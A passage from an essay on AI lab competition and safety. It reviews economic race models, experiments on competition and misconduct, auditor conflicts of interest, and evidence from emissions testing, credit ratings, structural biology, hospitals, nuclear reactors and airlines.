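where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both advance at top speed. If that growth rate is 20% a year and safety progresses at half the top speed, the threshold is 10% a year. At a constant hazard of 5% a year the firms would race, even though the chance of disaster within a decade would be about 39%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms which also cared about wider losses would slow down more readily.

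The later model also differs from Armstrong's on transparency. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to what they see, while firms in the later model can. Labs respond to each other all the time, so the later model is more realistic on this point. It suggests that labs should know about each other's internal deployments as well as their releases.

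Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. A month's delay sets each lab back but gives safety research more time.

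Gan calculates how much risk a month's delay would have to remove for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule that maximised their total value, the labs would accept a delay that cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the period) by at least 0.25 percentage points. If three labs were racing, each would require a cut of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the risk it creates, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize.

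| Arrangement in Gan's baseline | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the importance of arriving early so that three labs race at that speed. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12%, no setting produces the assumed race. The order of the rows is better supported than the numbers in them.

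In Gan's baseline model, a worried lab that simply slows down, as Sacks advises, reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone would. Its rivals don't respond at all to a small slowdown, and they slow down only somewhat in response to a larger one. Better safety research also loses some of its benefit because labs respond by racing faster. A 25% improvement in what the research yields would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to the same speed, but only to 66% once they speed up. Rival review could have the same side effect if it made labs confident enough to speed up.

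Gan finds that labs would voluntarily slow to the common-rule pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, because none could then get ahead. This doesn't contradict the Armstrong result, since knowing that a rival is ahead doesn't give a lab what it needs to catch up. Rival review through an API would mostly show labs whether a rival is ahead, so they would still have a reason to race.

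### What more competitors and more rules do

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and with more competitors the industry as a whole puts more of them into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. All would be better off if none raced, but a firm that drops out alone leaves the others to create the same danger.

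Competition can either hasten or delay releases. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's release. Waiting benefits that firm, but another firm still has to release first and expose the public to the risks.

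Regulation can be a mistake in some races. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and co-authors, describes a race of many rounds in which players are either safe and slow or unsafe and fast. Unlike in the Armstrong model, the risk falls only on the player who takes it. In a simplified version, an unsafe lab works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but loses its winnings with probability p. Against a safe rival, an unsafe lab can win the whole prize instead of half, and win it sooner, so it gains from being unsafe if 1.5(1 − p) is greater than 0.5, or p is below 67%. If both labs are unsafe, they still share the prize but get it sooner, so they do better than two safe labs only if 1.5(1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is below 33%.

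If the risk is between 33% and 67%, both labs cut corners on safety although each would prefer that neither did, and a safety rule helps them. If the risk is below 33%, the same rule slows both labs down and makes them worse off. This second result is a good reason not to regulate every AI product in the same way. It is a weak argument against rules for models that could cause a mass-casualty attack, because most of the people at risk from those models are outside the labs.

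### How close the real rivals are

The Armstrong formula depends on the size of the lead, and some data on leads is now available. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

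A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that was already in the lead. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini at the top, and the two models together kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

The next table compares five American developers by their highest-scoring models in the same data. It converts each score gap into time using Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024.

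| Developer | Model | Index score | Approximate distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 months |

Converting points to months is only roughly accurate. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but the average rate would convert their 8-point gap to more than six months. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is far too small to tell which was ahead. The index also can't measure unreleased models, so either company could have had a larger lead internally.

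On these figures the top two labs were almost level, which is the most dangerous position in the Armstrong model when both know it. The labs further behind look harmless in that model because they can't win by cutting corners, but that may be too reassuring. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high.

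### How well the assumptions fit

The least realistic assumption in the Armstrong model is that the race has one winner and then ends. An AI lab that loses first place can regain it a few weeks later and keeps selling its product in the meantime. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) allows for this by letting teams share a market in each round in proportion to their speed. If a lab loses little by coming second, enmity is low and labs can take more precautions. Frequent changes of leader therefore affect D/e in two opposite ways. They show that leads are small, which lowers the ratio, but they also suggest that losing a lead matters less, which raises it. The second effect disappears if the labs think that some future model, perhaps one that can improve itself, will give its owner a permanent lead.

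A race with several winners also has several sources of danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With enmity of 0.8 and equal influence on the risk, precautions fall by 40% when neither side knows its own or the other's capability, unless both would otherwise have been fully safe.

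The assumption that safety slows development is more realistic, though not for every kind of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A leading model typically stays in front for seven weeks, so a two-week review would take up more than a quarter of that time. But work that stops a coding agent from deleting customers' files also makes it a better product. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the same derivation would give D/(0.5e), which doubles the leader's safety in the first example from 0.25 to 0.5. Cheaper and faster tests would therefore help even if nothing else about the race changed. A review that every lab has to undergo would also set the leader back less than one it accepts alone, because its rivals would lose the same two weeks.

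Armstrong's model overstates how careful labs would be, because it assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team and as bad as any outcome can be. After a cyberattack on hospitals, the developer whose model made it possible might lose customers and pay damages but stay in business. Suppose a disaster left every lab with half the value of winning. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the highest safety level the leader could choose without being overtaken would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because the labs would have less to lose from a disaster, even though the damage to the public would be no smaller.

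## Experiments on competition, misconduct and auditing

The race models assume that a lab will drop precautions when it benefits from doing so. Experiments can show how people behave when they gain by cheating or by letting someone else come to harm. Competition could worsen their conduct by changing the payoffs, so that a careful person loses to a careless one, or by making people care less about the harm. The Armstrong model requires only the first effect, but the best-known experiment tested for the second.

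### Whether trading makes people care less

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought the ones that participants spared. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the €10. Of the 36 sellers who bargained, 72% accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral values.

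But the sellers had bargained for ten rounds, while the others had decided only once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition in an experiment with students in Zurich. Instead of a mouse, the participants could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India, in exchange for up to 20 francs for themselves. The table shows how many would do so for 10 francs or less.

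| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared 41.2% with 74.5%. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points, but its result still removes most of the support for the original conclusion.

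Repetition seems to matter more, partly because both studies scored each person by their lowest price over the ten rounds, so a single lapse could determine the score. Among people who decided alone and changed their price at least once, 89% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42% would in every round. This is relevant to developers because they decide on a new release every few weeks or months, and a lab that tests nine models properly but rushes the tenth can still cause a disaster.

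In these paired markets, sellers did not compete with each other, and a buyer or seller who refused to trade saved the mouse or the donation. A lab that holds back a dangerous model may see a rival release a similar one anyway, which gives it an excuse for releasing the model that these participants didn't have for trading.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) provides much better evidence on competition itself. It reports online experiments that independent research teams designed to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each design had to compare two groups, one that competed and one that did not. Huber and colleagues randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received, of which 45 became working experiments, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants, about 400 to each experiment. The teams registered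 their analyses beforehand and every result counted, so nobody could publish only the most striking ones.

In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each answer they claimed was correct. Those who competed received another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a random opponent. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, the best of 25 people at a tedious slider task won £10, and the participants then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

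Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. If behaviour in both groups followed a bell curve, a random person who competed would behave worse than a random person who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied considerably across the designs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, seven showed that competition worsened behaviour, two showed that it improved behaviour, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that chance explains only about 27% of the variation in the results and the rest comes from real differences between the designs. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour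 in roughly 30% of designs.

One team's experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. If a team picked one of these designs at random and recruited 400 people, 95% of its possible results would lie between −0.48 and 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, the range would only narrow to about −0.42 to 0.25. The team could measure the effect in its own design perfectly and still be badly wrong about competition elsewhere. This limit applies to both of the experiments with a single donation or mouse, and to the AI race experiments below.

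Of the features that might make competition harmful, the most relevant to AI is whether misconduct helps a person win, as it did in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the rest, though they had limited power to detect one. This feature, the type of misconduct and whether winning paid money together explained at most 6% of the disagreement among the results.

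The average effect may also be slightly smaller than the headline figure. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between people who had to compete and those who did not, and without those designs the estimate shrinks to −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect, but I would give that result little weight because half the data gives a less precise estimate and, across all 45 designs, the ratings did not predict the results.

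The participants were strangers online, competing as individuals for prizes of a few pounds. A lab could gain billions, which could strengthen the effect, but many people take part in its decisions, and colleagues and lawyers could restrain it. The average effect may also be the wrong measure, because in the Armstrong model the least careful of several equally capable teams wins. Competition could therefore be dangerous if it rewarded one reckless lab, even if most developers behaved no differently.

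### Playing an AI race

In two recent experiments, players chose between safety and speed. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies, and 340 people finished the game. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end.

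The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The payoffs may explain why. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points at the 60% maximum and 99 at the 90% maximum, so the higher risk barely reduces the expected gain from switching. A third group, added later with a maximum of 10%, chose Unsafe more often, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

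The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Labs might copy each other's shortcuts in the same way, but they might also copy each other's caution, as supporters of a race to the top hope. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern only in exploratory analysis and warn against treating it as causal.

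Their title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has weaker support. In the simplest regression that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind predicted more Unsafe choices after a round in which both players chose Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Many victims of a dangerous AI release would be people outside the company that released it, and people may take more risks when the harm falls on others.

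In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. The models behaved very differently under the same incentives, but they may not have understood the game, so the result doesn't establish that a developer's character matters as much as the pressure on it.

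Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in depth. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe choices varied from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same payoffs. The main comparison used seven other models, which may have followed the game better. In exploratory races with three to five players, Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, as some of the race models predict. But choices in a short game are poor evidence of how a company would decide on a release.

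### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Outside checks on a release also depend on the inspector's honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test this in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests auditors often didn't take them.

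The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of the plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of these auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors also received a bonus for accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more accurately and falsely passed a smaller share of plants. About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system were also releasing pollution at lower concentrations than the others. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

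A simple calculation shows why the changes could work. Suppose an honest but unfavourable report would cost an auditor F in future fees, because the client would hire someone else. A false report has a probability q of discovery and then costs the auditor P. A purely self-interested auditor lies if

F > q · P

If F is $1 million and q is 20%, the penalty must be at least $5 million to keep the auditor honest. If the client can't choose its auditor, F falls to roughly zero and even a small penalty is enough. A third-party evaluator that relies on a developer for its next contract has the same conflict of interest as an auditor chosen by its client. An external auditor under the White House accord would have it too if the developer could choose and replace the auditor.

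A competitor reviewing a model doesn't need the developer's fees, so it has less reason to approve a bad one. But it gains G if the release is delayed, and it would raise a false alarm if G > q · P. The Gujarat reforms would only partly solve this. Random assignment would make it harder for two labs to trade favours, but any competitor might still gain from the delay, even if reviewers were paid from a common pool.

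Repeating the reviewer's tests would help more, provided that someone outside the competing labs did it before the planned release. This would be harder than checking a factory, where technicians can measure the pollution again. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, so an exaggerated warning could pass as an honest difference of opinion. None of this comes directly from the experiment, which did not use competitors as auditors.

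Duflo and her colleagues also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. They roughly doubled visits to each plant, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from zero. The researchers think the effect was weak because any penalty was still several steps away from the inspection.

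This is a problem for Musk's plan, because more reviewers could produce more warnings without changing what developers release. In the audits that did reduce pollution, auditors sent their results to a regulator with power over the plants. These audits are evidence that independent inspectors can improve regulation, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could replace it.

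## Competition and safety in other industries

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and few of them ran a business. In several real industries, researchers have measured how safe or accurate firms' work was under different amounts of competition. Competition seems to have lowered quality in vehicle-emissions testing, credit ratings and structural biology. It seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. American reactors and airlines showed no clear decline in safety after deregulation.

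### Inspectors who compete for customers

Many American states let drivers choose who tests their car's exhaust. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, count 27 states that license several private firms to do the tests and 11 that run their own stations. A private garage has some discretion, which can save a sound car from failing by mistake. But the garage can also retest a marginal car until it passes, or test a cleaner car in its place.

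*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder et al., 2013) used 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State to compare garages with many and few local competitors. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Restrictions on prices left garages few ways to compete except by being lenient. Drivers choose the garage and want a certificate, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice.

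Garages don't choose their locations at random, so areas with many of them may also have newer or better-kept cars that would pass anyway. The loss of customers is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because drivers with more garages nearby can leave more easily even if every garage is honest. But it shows that an honest garage loses more customers by failing cars when it has more competitors.

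State oversight of vehicle inspections did not prevent serious abuses. In 2011 New York authorities arrested four inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars they had never tested, Automotive Fleet (2011) reported. Three state agencies had to investigate undercover to build the case.

Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a company is to default on its bonds, have a similar conflict of interest. The company pays for its rating and wants a high one, while investors use the rating for free. According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), agencies once charged investors instead, but this model declined in the early 1970s as cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share.

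Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the bond rating market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share rose from less than 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. Becker and Milbourn used this uneven growth to test how the two older agencies responded to competition, while allowing for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

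When Fitch's share was higher, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted bond yields and future defaults less accurately. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but when Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If 1% of the "safe" companies default in both cases, a "risky" rating means a 7.7% chance of default in a market with little competition but only 2.2% in a market with a lot of it, which makes the rating much less useful as a warning.

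Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts did not predict default less well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This counts against the possibility that competition only looked harmful because Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. That difficulty also wouldn't explain why the ratings were higher. The evidence is fairly strong for corporate bonds, but the study did not cover the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

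Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given rating agencies a reason to protect their reputations, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. Reputation was already a weak check because a bond may not mature for ten or 20 years, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was right. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the conclusion that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Even investors may not want an accurate rating if it would lower the value of bonds they own.

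Competition between evaluators can also improve their work. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had positive effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice and whose short-term forecasts are soon tested. They also cite a study that found insurance ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began competing with the only established agency. So the number of evaluators may matter less than who pays them and how quickly their mistakes become obvious.

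If AI developers choose and pay their third-party evaluators, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors under the old audit system, adding more evaluators could make certification less reliable, because a developer would find it easier to replace a strict one.

### Laboratories that race to publish

Developers racing to release a model have no inspector to corrupt, but they may rush their work. The closest evidence on rushing comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The archive also records objective measures of quality, such as the smallest detail the experiment could resolve.

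Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures. To estimate how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, they predicted its citations from facts such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the structures of these more important proteins two and a half months faster, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

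Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better test uses structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If important proteins are harder, these groups should have the same trouble with them. The quality of their work fell as proteins became more important, but by 0.4 standard deviations less than it did for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute that difference to competition and think it probably understates the effect, since the publicly funded groups may also care a little about being first.

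They also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. A randomly chosen group read that another team was probably working on the same thing, and the rest read that probably nobody else was. Those who expected a competitor planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, although the difference was between 5% and 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists may not want to admit that they would skip checks, or they may save time in ways the survey didn't ask about. A larger survey of more than 8,000 scientists in ten fields gave similar results, but fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed it.

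Scientists lose fairly little when another team publishes first. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although their work received less attention than the winners'. In the Armstrong model this would count as low enmity, which should allow more care. If scientists rush anyway, an AI lab that could lose customers and investors by coming second may rush too.

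It is also discouraging that teams in this field get most of the credit for being first even though quality is unusually easy to check. Any scientist can look up how well a team solved a structure. Similarly, publishing test results in a system card will do little to slow a release if customers care much more about getting the most capable model early than about those results.

Later teams solved many of the same proteins again and closed about three quarters of the quality gap. They usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000, so Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures. Developers can also improve a rushed AI model after release, but they can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

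### Hospitals that compete for patients

The most favourable result comes from a 2006 reform of England's National Health Service. Before the reform, public agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to the available hospitals. Afterwards, the government set the prices and patients had a choice of five hospitals, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. The government also gave patients information about quality of care and waiting times.

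In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) asked whether hospitals improved more where patients had real alternatives. The reform greatly increased competition for hospitals with several others nearby but barely changed it for isolated ones. The working-paper version used data from 162 hospitals with about 68,000 discharges a year each. In areas with more potential competition, patients became less likely to die and spent less time in hospital, and treatment costs did not rise.

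The comparison accounts for permanent differences between the two kinds of hospital, such as those between cities and rural areas, but it could still mislead if something else improved city hospitals after 2006. The reform also changed prices, patient choice and information together, so the study can't show whether competition would have saved lives without fixed prices.

Fixed prices probably helped. A hospital that received the same payment for each patient as its neighbours could not attract patients by being cheaper, so it had to offer care that they or their doctors preferred. Patients paid nothing (American Economic Association, 2016) and had good reason to choose the hospital where they were least likely to die. Price restrictions in New York had a very different effect, because drivers preferred a garage that would pass a dirty car. Fixing the price makes firms compete on whatever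 their customers value, which may not be safety.

### Reactors and airlines under a safety regulator

Customers can't easily choose a safe nuclear reactor, because electricity from a badly run plant is the same as electricity from a good one. An accident could also harm people who never bought the plant's electricity. If the reputation model is right, competition should therefore be dangerous in the nuclear industry.

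In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied how competition affected safety at American nuclear reactors after states opened their electricity markets. Utilities that charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to compete to sell power. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the rest, using several measures, and found that safety improved after the sales. The reactors also generated more electricity.

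The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined one of the main measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The dispute is over whether safety improved, so it largely leaves intact Hausman's more cautious conclusion that safety did not get worse.

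A plausible reason competition did no harm is that a shut-down reactor has no power to sell, so its owner loses money even if nobody was in danger. This gives the owner a reason to prevent common faults that stop production, but much less reason to spend money on preventing a meltdown that would probably never happen. Data on shutdowns can't show whether that spending fell.

The effect of competition is also hard to separate from other influences on the reactors. The sales brought new managers as well as new incentives, and buyers may have chosen plants they thought they could improve. Federal safety rules stayed in force throughout, and the operators already inspected each other's plants through an industry body.

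Airlines also kept their safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), when the government ended economic regulation of the industry in 1978. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. The paper mainly examined, though, whether an airline became less safe when it made less money.

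After a year in which an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it can't be explained by some airlines always having better managers who both make money and prevent accidents.

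The link between profit and safety appears mostly among smaller airlines. Each extra percentage point of profit margin reduced their accident rate by between 2% and 3%, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the FAA may supervise the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety when money is short. Another possible explanation is that they can borrow more easily. If the first explanation is right, regulation kept financial pressure from endangering passengers at the largest airlines, but her data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

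Madsen later examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a more complicated link between profits and safety. The airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU (Brigham Young University). Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The most dangerous time may be when a company is close to its target and a small saving could help it get there. An AI lab that is a few weeks behind a competitor, or about to miss a promised launch date, could be in a similar position.

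### Four questions about each industry

Four features of a market might explain why competition has such different effects: whether buyers can see quality, whether they bear the harm, whether prices are fixed, and whether a safety regulator already oversees the market. In the table, the buyer is whoever chooses the supplier.

| Industry | Could the buyer see quality? | Did the buyer bear the harm? | Was the price fixed? | Was a safety regulator in place? | What happened |
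|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | Saw only pass or fail | Mostly no | Restricted | Yes, the state | More competitors, more passes |
| Credit ratings | Saw the rating, not its accuracy | Mostly no, investors did | No | No, though a financial regulator approved agencies | Ratings became less accurate |
| Structural biology | Yes, through public scores | Partly, as later users of the work | No price | No | Faster, poorer work |
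| English hospitals | Partly, through published information | Yes | Yes | Yes, the state ran the service | Fewer deaths |
| US reactors | No | Mostly no | No longer | Yes | No clear harm, perhaps an improvement |
| US airlines | Partly, after accidents | Yes | No longer after 1978 | Yes | No rise in accident risk after deregulation |

None of the four questions alone separates the good results from the bad ones. Biologists still rushed when quality was visible, and garages were still dishonest when prices were restricted. Reactors did well even though their customers didn't see the danger or bear most of the harm.

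The cases suggest that competition is most dangerous when customers want something that makes the product less safe or less accurate. Drivers want a certificate, and companies want a high rating. A hospital patient wants to survive, so the hospital that competes hardest for patients has the strongest reason to protect them. Structural biology fits less well because nobody there prefers a poor structure. The problem is that researchers are rewarded for finishing first, which none of the four questions covers.

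All three favourable cases had public oversight of safety before competition increased, and they kept it afterwards. "Deregulation" gave electricity companies and airlines more freedom over prices and business decisions, but they still had to follow safety rules. These cases therefore show, at most, that competition need not make a regulated industry less safe, not that it can replace a safety regulator.

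Sacks could reply that the regulators may have made little difference. Reactor owners lose money during a shutdown and passengers avoid an airline that crashes, so companies might have kept their reactors and planes safe without regulation. The studies can't rule this out, because none of them compares a regulated industry with the same industry after losing its safety regulator. But New York's garages show that having a regulator isn't always enough. The regulator also has to be able to detect misconduct, and a garage can fake a test far more easily than an airline can hide a crash.

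### Where AI releases fit

For ordinary reliability, the AI market somewhat resembles the hospital and airline markets, because customers notice most failures and bear much of the loss. But the AI market has no fixed prices or established safety regulator. Competition could still improve reliability, as Sacks expects, because careful developers and their customers both want reliable products.

Customers neither see nor bear most of the risk that a model will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and some may prefer the more dangerous product. A security researcher whose model keeps refusing legitimate requests has good reason to choose one with weaker safeguards, just as the owner of an old car has reason to choose a lenient garage. If one developer loosens its safeguards to win these customers, its competitors will be under pressure to do the same.

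Fixing the price of AI wouldn't solve this, because developers would still compete on capability and on how rarely their models refuse. It might even increase the pressure to compete in these ways, as price restrictions probably did in New York. For the most serious risks, AI has customers whose interests conflict with the public's, as in the emissions market, and developers racing each other, as researchers do in structural biology. It also lacks the public oversight that all the favourable cases had. In the United States in 2026, no regulator had to approve a frontier model before release.

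The comparison is least reliable for catastrophes. Gaynor and colleagues could count deaths among millions of patients. Rose had 30 years of records, but fatal accidents were so rare that she relied mainly on data that included non-fatal ones. Researchers could measure how competition affects common AI failures, such as deleted files or bad code, in much the same way. But they could not use those failures to estimate the chance of a mass-casualty attack, because a developer might fix everything that annoys customers and still neglect a danger that has never caused harm.

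Regulators of older industries also know more about what to look for. They have learned from long experience which parts of an aircraft wear out and which reactor faults can lead to an accident. An official examining a new AI model may have to search for an ability that no earlier model had, and the developer may not know about it. The FAA's success therefore doesn't prove that a new AI regulator would do as well. That regulator would need tests that can find a danger before release, and rival labs would need them just as much.

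Finally, one bad decision by an AI developer can put more people at risk than one by a hospital. A careless hospital endangers its own patients, and nearby hospitals may gain patients by being safer. A fault in a popular AI model exists in every copy. The developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, perhaps within hours, which is faster than an airline could replace its aircraft. But it can't take back copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, and the danger remains even if customers later switch to a safer competitor.

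## Industries that police themselves

American reactor operators inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and they continued to do so after some of them began competing to sell electricity. INPO is the closest working example of the review by rivals that Musk wants for AI.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

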